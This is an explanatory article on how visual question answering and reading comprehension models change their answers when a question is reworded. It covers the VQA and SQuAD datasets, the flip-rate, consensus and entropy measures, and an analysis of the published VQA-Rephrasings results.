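# Question rephrasing robustness in visual question answering and reading comprehension

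## What are the two tasks, and what should a rephrased question leave unchanged?

A question-answering system is robust to question rephrasing if it keeps its answer when someone asks the same question in different words. Much of the research concerns two tasks. In visual question answering (VQA), a system receives an image and a free-form question, and returns a short answer. In extractive reading comprehension, it receives a passage and a question, and selects a span of words from the passage as its answer. From 2018 onward, researchers found that models with high scores on both tasks often changed an answer when only the wording of the question changed, which is called an answer flip.

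In *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked a leading VQA model the same question about a picture of a basket in four wordings, including "What is in the basket?" and "What is contained in the basket?". The model answered "banana", "remote", "paper" and "pizza". For another picture, it answered "yes" to two versions of "Is it safe to turn left?" and "no" to the other two, so two of the four answers had to be wrong.

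*Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing* (Gan and Ng, 2019) gives an example from reading comprehension. In the passage, growth in subscriber numbers elsewhere in Europe had flattened. When asked "What was happening to subscriber numbers in other areas of Europe?", a model correctly answered "flattened". When Gan and Ng replaced "happening to" with "going on with", the model answered "growth", which is nearly the opposite of the correct answer.

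### Images: VQA v2.0

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) began the standard VQA dataset in *VQA*. They took 204,721 photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes, and paid crowd workers to write three questions about each. They told the workers to write questions that would stump a "smart robot" but that anyone looking at the picture could easily answer. Ten other workers then answered each question in a brief phrase.

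In this first version, the opening words of a question were often enough to guess the answer, a weakness that matters for rephrasing. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions starting "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those starting "How many". Always answering "yes" to questions starting "Do you see a" scored 87%. Workers could see the picture as they wrote their questions, so they rarely asked about an object, such as a clock tower, unless it was there.

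To weaken these shortcuts, Goyal and colleagues showed workers 24 similar images for each question and asked them to pick one on which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The resulting dataset, VQA v2.0, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs on some 200,000 images. Workers found no suitable image for 22% of questions, and for about 9% the majority answer on the new image was the same as on the original. Even so, the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge, an annual contest on VQA data, scored 60.36% when Goyal and colleagues trained and tested it on the old data, but 54.22% when they tested the same model on the balanced set.

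In VQA v2.0, Goyal and colleagues kept the wording of each question and changed the picture so that the correct answer changed. A rephrasing test changes the wording while keeping the picture and the correct answer the same. A model can improve on VQA v2.0 without improving on a rephrasing test.

Scoring has to cope with people who disagree. One worker may write "white" where another writes "tan" or "off-white", and the average question in the 2015 data has 2.70 distinct answers. Agrawal and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. For an answer $a$,

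$$\text{accuracy}(a)=\min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave } a}{3},\ 1\right).$$

In practice, VQA's scoring code applies the formula to every set of nine annotators out of the ten and averages the results, according to the project's *Results Format Overview*. This keeps machine scores comparable with human ones. Suppose three of the ten people wrote "tan". Of the ten possible sets of nine, seven include all three "tan" answers and give full credit, while the other three include only two and give 2/3, so the average is 0.9. By the same calculation, an answer earns 0.3 if one person gave it, 0.6 if two did, and full credit if four or more did.

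Before matching, the code lower-cases the answer, turns number words into digits and drops articles and most punctuation. It does not recognise synonyms, so "happy" and "joyful" count as different answers. This is one reason people reach only 83.30% on the 2015 photographs, although they reach 95.77% on yes/no questions. It also means that a flip does not always lower the score, since a model that moves from "white" to "tan" when the wording changes may earn credit for both answers.

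Most VQA models of this period chose an answer from a fixed list rather than composing one. Agrawal and colleagues used the 1,000 most frequent answers, which covered 82.67% of the answers in their training and validation data. *VQA-E* (2018), a project on explaining VQA answers, used the 3,129 correct answers that appeared more than eight times in training. Its model gives every candidate a score between 0 and 1, and is trained to match that score to the accuracy the candidate would earn against the human annotators' answers. The candidate with the highest score becomes the answer, so when the top two scores are nearly equal, a small shift in how the model encodes the question is enough to change the answer.

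### Text: SQuAD

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*) from 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answer to each in the text. The interface prompted them to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting. The dataset has 107,785 question-answer pairs. Other workers supplied at least two more answers to each development and test question.

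A SQuAD model's answer can be any span in the passage, rather than an entry from a list of answers. According to Gan and Ng, most models compute one probability distribution for the first word of the answer and another for the last, and the end must come after the start. In the subscriber example, "growth" and "flattened" are in the same clause, so the flip moved the answer by only a few words.

SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers that equal one of the human answers. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. The code in NAVER's *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset*, a copy on the South Korean internet company's site, first lower-cases both answers and strips punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". It then computes

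$$P=\frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the model's answer}},\qquad R=\frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the human answer}},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Rajpurkar and colleagues mention "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough" as a typical human disagreement. If the model selects the first and the human answer is the second, the two answers share two words, and the human answer has four after "the" is removed. So $P=2/2=1$, $R=2/4=0.5$, and $F_1=2(1)(0.5)/1.5\approx 0.67$, while exact match is 0. If another annotator had highlighted just "monsoon trough", both scores would be 1, because the script keeps the best match over all the human answers. In the subscriber flip, "growth" shares no word with "flattened", so it scores 0 on both measures.

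Rajpurkar and colleagues put human performance at 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. Models soon passed that. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) uses a higher human F1 of 91.22 for version 1.1 of the dataset and dates the first model to beat it to September 2018. By 2020 the best F1 was 95.38, which left little room for improvement on the benchmark.

### The models that recur

The rephrasing experiments repeatedly use four image models. BUTD (bottom-up top-down attention), from *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017), uses an object detector to propose image regions, then weights those regions according to the question. *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) describes the entry built on these region features that won the 2017 VQA Challenge. Pythia began as a modular reimplementation of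 BUTD and was the basis of the 2018 winner. According to *Pythia v0.1* (2018), a series of small changes improved its accuracy significantly. BAN (bilinear attention networks) weighs question words and image regions jointly. MUTAN encodes the whole question as a single vector and combines it with the image features through a compressed form of multiplication.

Shah and colleagues list accuracies of 63.20% for MUTAN, 66.25% for BUTD, 68.43% for Pythia and 69.64% for BAN on a standard portion of the VQA v2.0 test set. BAN's accuracy was the highest at the time for a single model without extra training data.

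Three models recur in the work on text: BiDAF, DrQA and BERT. BiDAF computes attention in both directions, from passage to question and from question to passage. DrQA's reader runs recurrent networks over the passage and the question, and is one half of a system that answers questions from all of Wikipedia. BiDAF and DrQA perform similarly, with official development-set F1 scores of 77.3 and 78.0 on NAVER's *SQuAD* results page. BERT is a transformer network that its developers first trained on large amounts of unlabelled text and then adapted to particular tasks. Of the three, only BERT beat the human score on SQuAD.

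### Three demands on a model

A rephrasing changes the wording of a question without changing the image or passage, and it should keep the same correct answer. Shah and colleagues give "Do you know how many parking meters are there?" as a rephrasing of "How many parking meters do you see?". Read literally, the new version is a yes/no question, but people understand that the speaker wants a number, and a useful system should too. Deciding whether two questions have the same meaning therefore depends on human judgment about intent.

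When a rephrasing is fair, three properties we might want from a model are easy to confuse. Correctness means that the answer agrees with what people say. Sameness across rephrasings means that the answer does not change when only the wording does. Logical consistency means that the answers to different questions do not contradict one another. Suppose a photograph shows a red rose, and three imaginary models answer as follows.

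| | "What color is the rose?" | "What is the color of the rose?" | "Is the rose red?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | red | red | no |
| Model B | yellow | yellow | no |
| Model C | red | yellow | yes |

Model A answers the color question correctly in both wordings, but its third answer contradicts them. Model B gives the same color answer in both wordings and its answers don't contradict each other, but all three are wrong. Model C also gets two of three answers right, but its answer to the color question changes with the wording.

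Agrawal and colleagues included a real baseline that is even cruder than Model B. It answers "yes" to every question, so rephrasing never changes its answer, yet it scores 29.66%. It would also answer "yes" to both "Is the door open?" and "Is the door closed?". Giving the same answer is therefore worth little by itself, and a test that rewarded only that would rank this baseline first.

A model that answered every question correctly in every wording would meet all three demands. Real models make mistakes, so they can meet some of the demands but not others, depending on which questions and wordings they get wrong.

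### Why ordinary test sets miss the fault

Suppose two models answer ten questions, each in its original wording and in one rephrasing. Both models get six originals and six rephrasings right. The first gets the same six questions right in both wordings. The second gets only two questions right in both wordings, and gets each of the other eight right in one wording and wrong in the other. Both have an accuracy of 60%, so an ordinary test set, which contains only the originals, would not show the difference.

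The way the data was collected also gave workers little reason to rephrase questions. In VQA, each later question-writer saw the questions already asked about the image. This was meant to increase diversity, so it discouraged workers from rewording one another's questions. SQuAD's workers wrote several different questions about a paragraph and had no reason to ask the same one twice.

The test questions also come from the same source as the training questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues assigned articles at random, 80% to training and 10% each to development and test, so the same crowd, following the same instructions, wrote the questions for all three parts. Gan and Ng argue that scores on such a test set tend to overestimate how well a model will do on other unseen questions. The opening-word shortcuts in the first VQA dataset show how this can happen. A model that has learned to answer "yes"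 after "Do you see a" is not penalised on a test set whose question writers favour the same opening, but it loses that cue when the opening changes.

The SQuAD paper gave an early hint of the problem by measuring how much each question differed in grammatical structure from the sentence containing its answer. As this difference grew, the scores of the paper's simple model fell, while human scores stayed stable. The paper suggested that the size of such a fall could help show whether a model generalises in the right way. This is not a rephrasing test, because questions that differ more from their answer sentence may also be harder for other reasons. Ruling those out requires keeping the question's meaning and changing only its wording.

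*Contrast and Classify* (2021), a paper on training VQA models, says a model should give the same answer to two paraphrases of a question, and cites assistance for visually impaired users as a reason. Testing this takes purpose-built data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (Kabir, Haque and colleagues, 2024) classes such collections as diagnostic datasets, which are usually small sets that test one ability and complement the general benchmarks. Shah and colleagues built one, VQA-Rephrasings, by having people write three rephrasings for each of 40,504 VQA v2.0 questions. Gan and Ng made two smaller sets from SQuAD's development questions.

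## How is a change of answer measured?

Of the two imaginary models with 60% accuracy, the steady model gets the same six of ten questions right in both wordings, while the erratic model gets only two right in both. Researchers use four main measures to tell such models apart: the accuracy drop, the flip rate, the consensus score and the entropy of the answers. The accuracy drop and the consensus score require the correct answers. The flip rate and the entropy only compare a model's answers with one another, so they also work on unlabelled questions.

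### Accuracy drop

$$\text{drop}=\text{accuracy on original questions}-\text{accuracy on their rephrasings}$$

Gan and Ng compare exact match and F1 scores on original and rephrased SQuAD questions, and Shah and colleagues list VQA accuracy separately for originals and rephrasings. Developers can use the drop to estimate how much accuracy they will lose, on average, when users word their questions differently from the test set.

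But gains and losses can cancel out. The steady and erratic models both have a drop of zero, even though the erratic model changes its answer to eight of the ten questions. *BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022), a benchmark for the consistency of language models, gives a similar example with ten predictions. Two go from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, so accuracy stays at 80% while 40% of the answers differ. A drop of zero is therefore only weak evidence that a model has no fault, although a large drop on fair rephrasings is good evidence that it has one.

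### Flip rate

The flip rate counts changed answers directly. For $N$ pairs of an original question $q_i$ and a rephrasing $q_i'$, with $a(q)$ the model's answer to $q$,

$$\text{flip rate}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[a(q_i)=a(q_i')\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. Jang and colleagues use this formula. It rewards sameness and takes no account of whether the answers are right.

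When each question has several rephrasings, one can count the share of rephrasings that change the answer or the share of questions with at least one rephrasing that does. The second figure is higher, sometimes much higher. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, uses the second measure, counting a question as flipped if at least one rephrasing changes the model's yes/no answer. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) reports both kinds of figure for small changes to the image, such as shifting it by a few pixels. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 7% of the altered images changed the answer, but 36% of the original images had at least one altered version that did.

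Each image had 27 altered versions. If the 7% of versions that flipped the answer had been spread at random, about $1-0.93^{27}\approx 86\%$ of images would have had at least one flip. The actual figure was far lower because the flips clustered on a minority of images. Similarly, if 10% of rephrasings flip the answer and each question has three rephrasings, between 10% and 30% of questions have at least one flip, depending on how the flips cluster. With ten rephrasings per question, the share could reach 100%. Per-question flip rates are therefore not comparable between test sets with different numbers of rephrasings per question.

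The measured rate also depends on which wording counts as the original. Suppose a model answers "red" to three wordings and "yellow" to the fourth. If the fourth is a rephrasing, one of the three rephrasings has changed the answer, but if it is the original, all three have. Comparing every pair of wordings removes this dependence, giving three disagreements out of six pairs in either case. When Sadanandan and Behzadan tried the pairwise version on 500 questions, it correlated strongly with their usual rate ($r=0.94$) and ranked the models in the same order.

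*Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses "flip" more narrowly, counting only answers that change from right to wrong. Its figures leave out changes from wrong to right and from one wrong answer to another.

### Consensus score

Shah and colleagues designed the consensus score, CS($k$), to require correct answers across wordings. For a question with $n$ wordings, including the original, CS($k$) is the share of all subsets of $k$ wordings in which the model answers every wording correctly.

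Suppose there are four wordings, A, B, C and D, and the model gets only D wrong.

- For $k=1$, three of the four single wordings are right, so CS(1) = 0.75.
- For $k=2$, there are six pairs, and only AB, AC and BC avoid D, so CS(2) = 3/6 = 0.5.
- For $k=3$, only ABC avoids D out of four triples, so CS(3) = 0.25.
- For $k=4$, the one subset includes D, so CS(4) = 0.

In general, if the model gets $c$ of the $n$ wordings right, an all-correct subset has to come entirely from those $c$. There are $\binom{c}{k}$ such subsets, so

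$$CS(k)=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

which is zero when $k$ is larger than $c$. This is also the probability that the model gets $k$ wordings right if someone picks them at random without repeats. Averaged over a whole test set with four wordings per question, CS(1) is the share of all wordings the model gets right, and CS(4) is the share of questions it gets right in all four.

The score never rises as $k$ increases, and how fast it falls shows how the errors are distributed. If a model with a CS(1) of 60% gets each question either right in all four wordings or wrong in all four, its CS(4) is also 60%. If its errors are independent across wordings, its CS(4) is about $0.6^4$, or 13%. With two wordings per question, the steady and erratic models both have a CS(1) of 0.6, but the steady model's CS(2) is 0.6 and the erratic model's is 0.2.

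A low CS(4) doesn't by itself show whether a model is inaccurate or inconsistent across wordings. A model that gets 30% of questions right in every wording and the rest wrong in every wording has a CS(4) of 30%, but so could a much more accurate model that often gets one wording of a question wrong. Comparing CS(4) with CS(1) distinguishes the two models.

Shah and colleagues define "correct" leniently, accepting any answer with a VQA accuracy above zero. An answer that just one of the ten annotators gave, worth 0.3 in ordinary scoring, therefore counts in full. As a result, MUTAN's CS(1) is 56.68%, while its ordinary accuracy averaged over the same four wordings works out at 49.9%. The lenient definition can also hide changes of answer, since a model that switches among answers that different annotators gave can still have a CS(4) of 1.

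### Answer entropy

Entropy measures how widely the answers scatter. If $p_a$ is the share of wordings to which the model gives answer $a$, then

$$H=-\sum_a p_a\log_2 p_a .$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Four identical answers give 0 bits, and a three-to-one split gives 0.81. The model that gave four different answers about the same basket (banana, remote, paper and pizza) scores 2 bits, the maximum for four wordings. Rosenfeld and colleagues call a sample stable when its entropy is exactly zero, meaning no wording changed the answer. Entropy does not require treating one wording as the original. Like the flip rate, it measures consistency regardless of whether the answers are correct.

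*What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) applies entropy to text classification, using 30 rephrasings of the task description. It divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of possible classes so that the score runs from 0 to 1. This suits tasks with a few classes, but a typical VQA model has 3,129 candidate answers, so four different answers to four rephrasings would score only $2/\log_2 3129\approx 0.17$.

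*How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (2023) uses the variation ratio, which is the share of answers that differ from the most common one. It is easier to explain than entropy but coarser. With four answers, a two-two split and a two-one-one split both score 0.5, while their entropies are 1 and 1.5 bits.

### Where the measures disagree

Suppose the correct answer to a question is "red". The table shows invented sets of answers to four wordings of the question, with the original first. The flip rate here is the share of the three rephrasings whose answer differs from the original's.

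| Answers | Accuracy drop | Flip rate | CS(2) | CS(4) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, red, red, red | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| yellow, yellow, yellow, yellow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red, red, red, yellow | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.81 |
| yellow, red, red, red | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.81 |
| yellow, blue, green, pink | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A model that always gives the wrong answer "yellow" has no flips, zero entropy and no accuracy drop, but its consensus score is zero. If a model gets only the original wording wrong, its accuracy is higher on the rephrasings, so its accuracy drop is negative even though its flip rate is at its maximum. A model that gives four different wrong answers has the same accuracy drop and consensus score as the one that always answers "yellow", and only the flip rate and entropy distinguish them.

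Reporting both accuracy and consistency covers most of these cases. *MM-R³* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, 2024), a consistency benchmark for vision-language models, also combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean, $2xy/(x+y)$. A model that is perfectly consistent but never correct scores zero. The combined score is useful for ranking models, but it doesn't show whether a model lacks accuracy or consistency.

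Answers can also agree by chance. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 90% of questions in either wording, regardless of what they ask. Its two answers will agree $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of the time, a flip rate of only 18%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by computing $(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In this example, kappa is zero. Chance agreement is much rarer when a question has many possible answers, so flip rates on yes/no questions are hard to compare with those on open questions.

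### Different words for the same answer

If a model answers "bike" to one wording of a question and "bicycle" to another, a program that compares strings counts this as a change of answer. The usual remedy is to normalise the answers first, but the normalisation in VQA's scoring code does not merge synonyms.

Giving partial credit for shared words does not reliably separate harmless changes of answer from serious ones. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which a reading comprehension model is asked about the result of some publicity and answers "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct". When "What has" in the question becomes "What's", the model answers "teacher misconduct", which is wrong because the publicity did not cause the misconduct. The second answer still scores an F1 of 0.57 against the first. That is not far below the 0.67 for "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon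 trough", where the difference is harmless.

Comparing the meanings of answers works better. Chou and colleagues treat two answers as consistent if a sentence-similarity model scores them above 0.7. This cut-off is rough, because the same kind of model gives "person" and "baseball player" about 0.54, although both can describe the same figure. A language model can also judge whether an answer matches the correct one. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 prompt templates on text benchmarks. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under conventional automatic scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With a language model as judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

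Hua and colleagues conclude that much reported sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. Their evidence is strong for average accuracy, but gains and losses can cancel in an average. When people marked a sample of the answers by hand, correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of questions and varied for the other 27%.

### Answers that change without any rephrasing

The 2019 VQA models that choose from a fixed list of answers give the same answer each time to the same image and question. Many later models write their answers word by word and pick at random among the likely words, so they can give different answers to an identical question. A naive flip rate counts these random changes as effects of the rephrasing. Rosenfeld and colleagues turned off the random sampling. Chou and colleagues instead asked each question four times in the same words to measure how much the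 answers varied without rephrasing.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, a study of language models that grade other models' output, subtract that baseline:

$$\Delta=\text{agreement across two wordings}-\text{agreement across two identical prompts}.$$

A negative value means that a model agrees with itself less across rewordings than across repetitions of the same prompt. The subtraction can mislead when a model is very noisy. On a task of rating summaries, Claude Haiku's agreement with itself fell 20.6 points, from 99.8% on identical prompts to 79.2% across wordings. DeepSeek V4 Flash fell only 5.4 points, from 67.0% to 61.6%, but it had much less agreement to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret results where agreement on identical prompts is below 90%.

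The size of the edit matters too. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses rephrasing as a control for judging other changes to a prompt, and matches the two by the share of the text they alter. Without this matching, one kind of rephrasing may seem more harmful than another just because it changes more words.

### Rephrasings that change the question

If a rephrasing changes the question's meaning, a changed answer may be right. Automatic rephrasings need especially careful checking. Human raters judged only 78.1% of those from Gan and Ng's system equivalent to the originals, so Gan and Ng kept a rephrasing only if both of its raters accepted it. Shah and colleagues also had people check their human-written rephrasings.

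Even a good set of rephrasings contains some errors. In a sample of 300 rephrasings from Chou and colleagues' benchmark, people judged 93% equivalent to the original questions. A perfect model could therefore have a flip rate of up to about 7%. If each question has three rephrasings and errors fall at random, about 20% of questions would have at least one faulty rephrasing. For example, some models answered "yes" instead of "copper" to the benchmark's rephrasing "Can you identify the material from which the vessels in the picture were made?" Whether "yes" counts as a model error depends on how literally one reads the question.

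Checkers also need to decide when two questions are equivalent. In a photograph of a red rose in a red vase, "What color is the rose?" and "What color is the vase?" have the same answer but are different questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan set a stricter test, keeping a rephrasing only if it would have the same yes/no answer as the original on every possible chest X-ray. One language model applied this rule, and a second checked 500 of its decisions and agreed with 458.

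## How often did VQA models fail on human-written rephrasings?

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested four existing VQA models on a sample of VQA v2.0 questions and on versions that people had reworded. The most accurate model scored 65% on the original questions and 56% on the reworded ones. It answered only about 40% of the questions correctly in all four wordings. These figures come from VQA-Rephrasings, and their strength as evidence depends partly on how people wrote the rephrasings.

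### Writing and checking the rephrasings

Shah and colleagues randomly drew one question for each of the 40,504 images in the VQA v2.0 validation set, which has 214,354 questions. Whitehead, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning from Lexical Perturbations for Consistent Visual Question Answering* that researchers commonly use this set when they need the correct answer to every question, because the test answers are not public.

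A writer then rephrased each question three times, seeing the question and its answer but not the image. According to the instructions in Shah and colleagues' supplement, writers could use synonyms, change the word order or make the question more concise. They could not submit very minor tweaks or use the same strategy for all three rephrasings.

The instructions also listed three bad rephrasings of "What color are the plastic utensils?". "Do you think the plastic utensils are white in color?" calls for a yes or no instead of a color. "Plastic utensils, what color?" is ungrammatical, and "What color are the utensils?" leaves out "plastic". Shah and colleagues had tried four versions of the instructions on 50 questions, varying whether they included good and bad examples. They judged that showing only bad examples worked best.

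In a second stage, checkers compared each rephrasing with its original and flagged those that had incorrect grammar or would plausibly have a different answer. They flagged 1,320 of the 121,512 rephrasings, about 1.1%, which writers then replaced. Including the originals, the finished set has 162,016 questions. In a typical group, "Is the horse running?" has the rephrasings "Does the horse appear to be running?", "Does it look like the horse is running?" and "Is the horse in a running motion?".

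### Accuracy on the two sets of questions

Shah and colleagues trained four existing models on the training split of VQA v2.0 and used the rephrasings only for testing. The table gives their results in percent, with the drop calculated from the two accuracy columns. CS($k$) is the consensus score for subsets of $k$ wordings.

| Model | Originals | Rephrasings | Drop | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) |
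|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 59.08 | 46.87 | 12.21 | 56.68 | 43.63 | 38.94 | 32.76 |
| BUTD | 61.51 | 51.22 | 10.29 | 60.55 | 46.96 | 40.54 | 34.47 |
| Pythia | 64.08 | 54.20 | 9.88 | 63.43 | 52.03 | 45.94 | 39.49 |
| BAN | 64.97 | 55.87 | 9.10 | 64.88 | 53.08 | 47.45 | 39.87 |

All four models lost a lot of accuracy on the rephrasings, though the more accurate models lost somewhat less. BAN beats MUTAN by 5.9 points on the original questions but loses 9.1 points when the wording changes, so it does worse on rephrasings than MUTAN does on the originals.

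The drop also sets a minimum for the rate of answer flips. A model's score on a question changes only if its answer changes, and a changed answer can lower that score by at most 100 points. BAN's average fell by 9.1 points, so at least 9.1% of its answers to rephrasings must differ from its answers to the original questions. For MUTAN, the minimum is 12.2%. The true rates are probably well above these minimums, because flips that raise the score offset flips that lower it, and swapping one wrong answer for another leaves the score unchanged.

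Some rephrasings reversed Pythia's answer, as when it answered "taking off" to one wording of a question and "landing" to another. In a different example, where the correct answer was "yellow", it answered "yellow" to two wordings and "blue" to two others. Shah and colleagues plotted how much weight the model gave to each part of the image, and found that some rephrasings made it miss the relevant region as well as change its answer.

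Jolly and Kapoor retrained BUTD with slightly different settings in *Can Pre-training help VQA with Lexical Variations?* (2020). Their version scored 63.13% on the original questions and 54.27% on the rephrasings, a drop of 8.9 points compared with 10.3 in the first experiment. Accuracy fell in both experiments, though the size of the drop depends a little on the training run.

Jolly and Kapoor also split the scores by type of answer:

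| Type of answer | Originals | Rephrasings | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 81.27 | 75.73 | 5.54 |
| Number | 41.53 | 33.08 | 8.45 |
| Other | 54.98 | 43.52 | 11.46 |

Scores fell least on yes/no questions. This is partly to be expected, since a model that handles the new wording badly will still often give the right answer when only two are likely. On the other two question types, BUTD lost about a fifth of its original score.

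### Right in every wording

Pythia, the basis of the 2018 VQA Challenge winner, had a CS(4) of 39.49%. That means it answered about 16,000 of the 40,504 questions correctly in all four wordings, and got at least one wording wrong for the other 24,500.

Comparing CS(4) with CS(1) shows how much of this is due to the wording. MUTAN answered 56.68% of all wordings correctly. Questions it got right in all four wordings account for 32.76 of those points. The remaining 23.92 points, about 42% of its correct answers, come from questions it got wrong in at least one of the other three wordings. The share is 43% for BUTD, 38% for Pythia and 39% for BAN.

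CS(1) and CS(4) also give a tighter lower bound on flips than accuracy does. The 23.92-point gap between MUTAN's two scores equals an average of 0.96 correct answers per question ($4\times 0.2392$), all from questions with at least one wrong answer. Such a question can have at most three correct answers, so MUTAN must have changed its answer between wordings on at least $0.96/3$, or 32%, of the questions. The same calculation gives minimums of 32% to 35% for the other models. Switches between two accepted answers don't add to these figures, because the consensus score counts both as correct.

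MUTAN's CS(4) of 32.76% is almost exactly halfway between two extremes. The score would be about 10% ($0.5668^4$) if the model's errors were independent across wordings, and 56.68% if rewording a question never changed whether the model answered it correctly. The other three models' scores are also close to halfway between their extremes.

Differences in difficulty between questions can produce scores like MUTAN's, so the scores don't establish that it recognised about half of the rephrasings as the same question. A model that treats every wording as a separate question, with a 90% chance of success on the easy half of the questions and a 23% chance on the hard half, would have a CS(1) of 56.5% and a CS(4) of about 33%, nearly the same as MUTAN's. A CS(4) well above 10% is therefore weak evidence that a model connects different wordings of a question.

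### Some of the published scores cannot all be right

The consensus scores in a row constrain one another because they all depend on how many wordings of each question the model got right. The published scores for MUTAN are inconsistent with one another.

With four wordings, a question that the model gets right in exactly three contributes 1/4 to CS(3), 1/2 to CS(2) and nothing to CS(4). A question with all four right contributes 1 to each. The difference between CS(3) and CS(4) must therefore come entirely from questions with exactly three right, and those questions contribute twice as much to CS(2). Questions with exactly two right can only add to CS(2), so

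$$CS(2)\ \ge\ CS(4)+2\,[CS(3)-CS(4)].$$

For MUTAN, the right-hand side is $32.76+2\times 6.18=45.12$, but the published CS(2) is 43.63. Taken literally, the row means MUTAN got exactly two wordings right for about −9% of the questions.

| Model | Lowest possible CS(2) | Published CS(2) |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 45.12 | 43.63 |
| BUTD | 46.61 | 46.96 |
| Pythia | 52.39 | 52.03 |
| BAN | 55.03 | 53.08 |

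Pythia and BAN also fail the check. BUTD barely passes, and its scores imply an odd distribution, with exactly three wordings answered correctly for 24% of questions, exactly two for only 2%, and exactly one for 27%. Rounding to two decimals could shift the comparison by about 0.02 points, too little to explain the failures. The definition doesn't explain them either, because later researchers' scores for their own models on the same set satisfy the inequality, both in *Contrast and Classify* and in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models* (Li, Gan and Liu, 2020).

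BUTD scored 65.05% on the whole validation set but 61.51% on the sampled originals, while BAN scored 66.04% and 64.97%. With a random sample of 40,504 questions, chance would typically move a score by about a quarter of a point. Taking one question per image gives less weight to images with many questions, which might lower every model's score a little, but this does not obviously explain why BUTD's score fell three times as much as BAN's.

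It isn't clear which of the consensus scores are wrong. The 42% figure for MUTAN uses only CS(1) and CS(4), so errors in the two middle columns would not affect it. If the error is in CS(4) alone, the true value must be at least 34.25%, and the 42% figure would fall to 40% or less. I trust the ordinary accuracies more because Jolly and Kapoor found a similar drop, and I treat the consensus scores of these four models as approximate.

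### How much of the drop comes from the wording?

A drop in accuracy counts against a model only if the rephrasings keep the original meaning, and a few of the examples that Shah and colleagues published are doubtful. "Is this a low calorie meal?" became "Is this meal healthy?", although a bowl of nuts could be healthy and high in calories. "Are all the ducks swimming?" became "Are all of the ducks on the water swimming?", which has a different answer if one duck is standing on the bank. The writer couldn't check this without seeing the image. "Which sign is for a fast food company?" became "What fast food company is this sign for?", whose answer is a company instead of a sign.

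Showing writers the answer may have encouraged this. A writer who knows the answer is "fishing boats" can turn "Does this harbor cater to luxury yachts or fishing boats?" into "Are there more yachts or fishing boats?" without changing the answer. With a different image, the two questions could easily have different answers.

Faulty rephrasings are unlikely to explain the whole drop. Suppose a model gets no credit on any faulty rephrasing, and that faulty rephrasings are equally common among the questions it gets right and wrong. Then 14% of the rephrasings would have to be faulty to explain BAN's drop, and 21% to explain MUTAN's. The checkers flagged only 1.1%. They may have been lenient, but even a fault rate of 7%, the share that people rejected in the later benchmark by Chou and colleagues, would explain at most half of BAN's drop.

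A human score on the rephrasings would help to settle this, but Shah and colleagues don't report one. The ten reference answers for each question came from people who read the original wording. If new people answered the rephrasings, some would probably give answers that none of the ten had given, and their consensus score would show how high a model could reasonably get. Without that score, the only available ceiling is 100%, which is too high.

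Rephrasings also differ from the training questions in style. Li and colleagues report that training questions average 6.20 words and VQA-Rephrasings questions average 7.15. The second figure covers all 162,016 questions, including the originals, so the rephrasings alone must average about 7.4 words. Jolly and Kapoor found that the training and validation questions have similar length distributions while VQA-Rephrasings has a different one, and they attribute part of the drop to this shift. The original wordings have an advantage because they resemble the training questions. Comparing a model's answers to the three rephrasings with one another would remove this advantage, but the published consensus scores always include the original.

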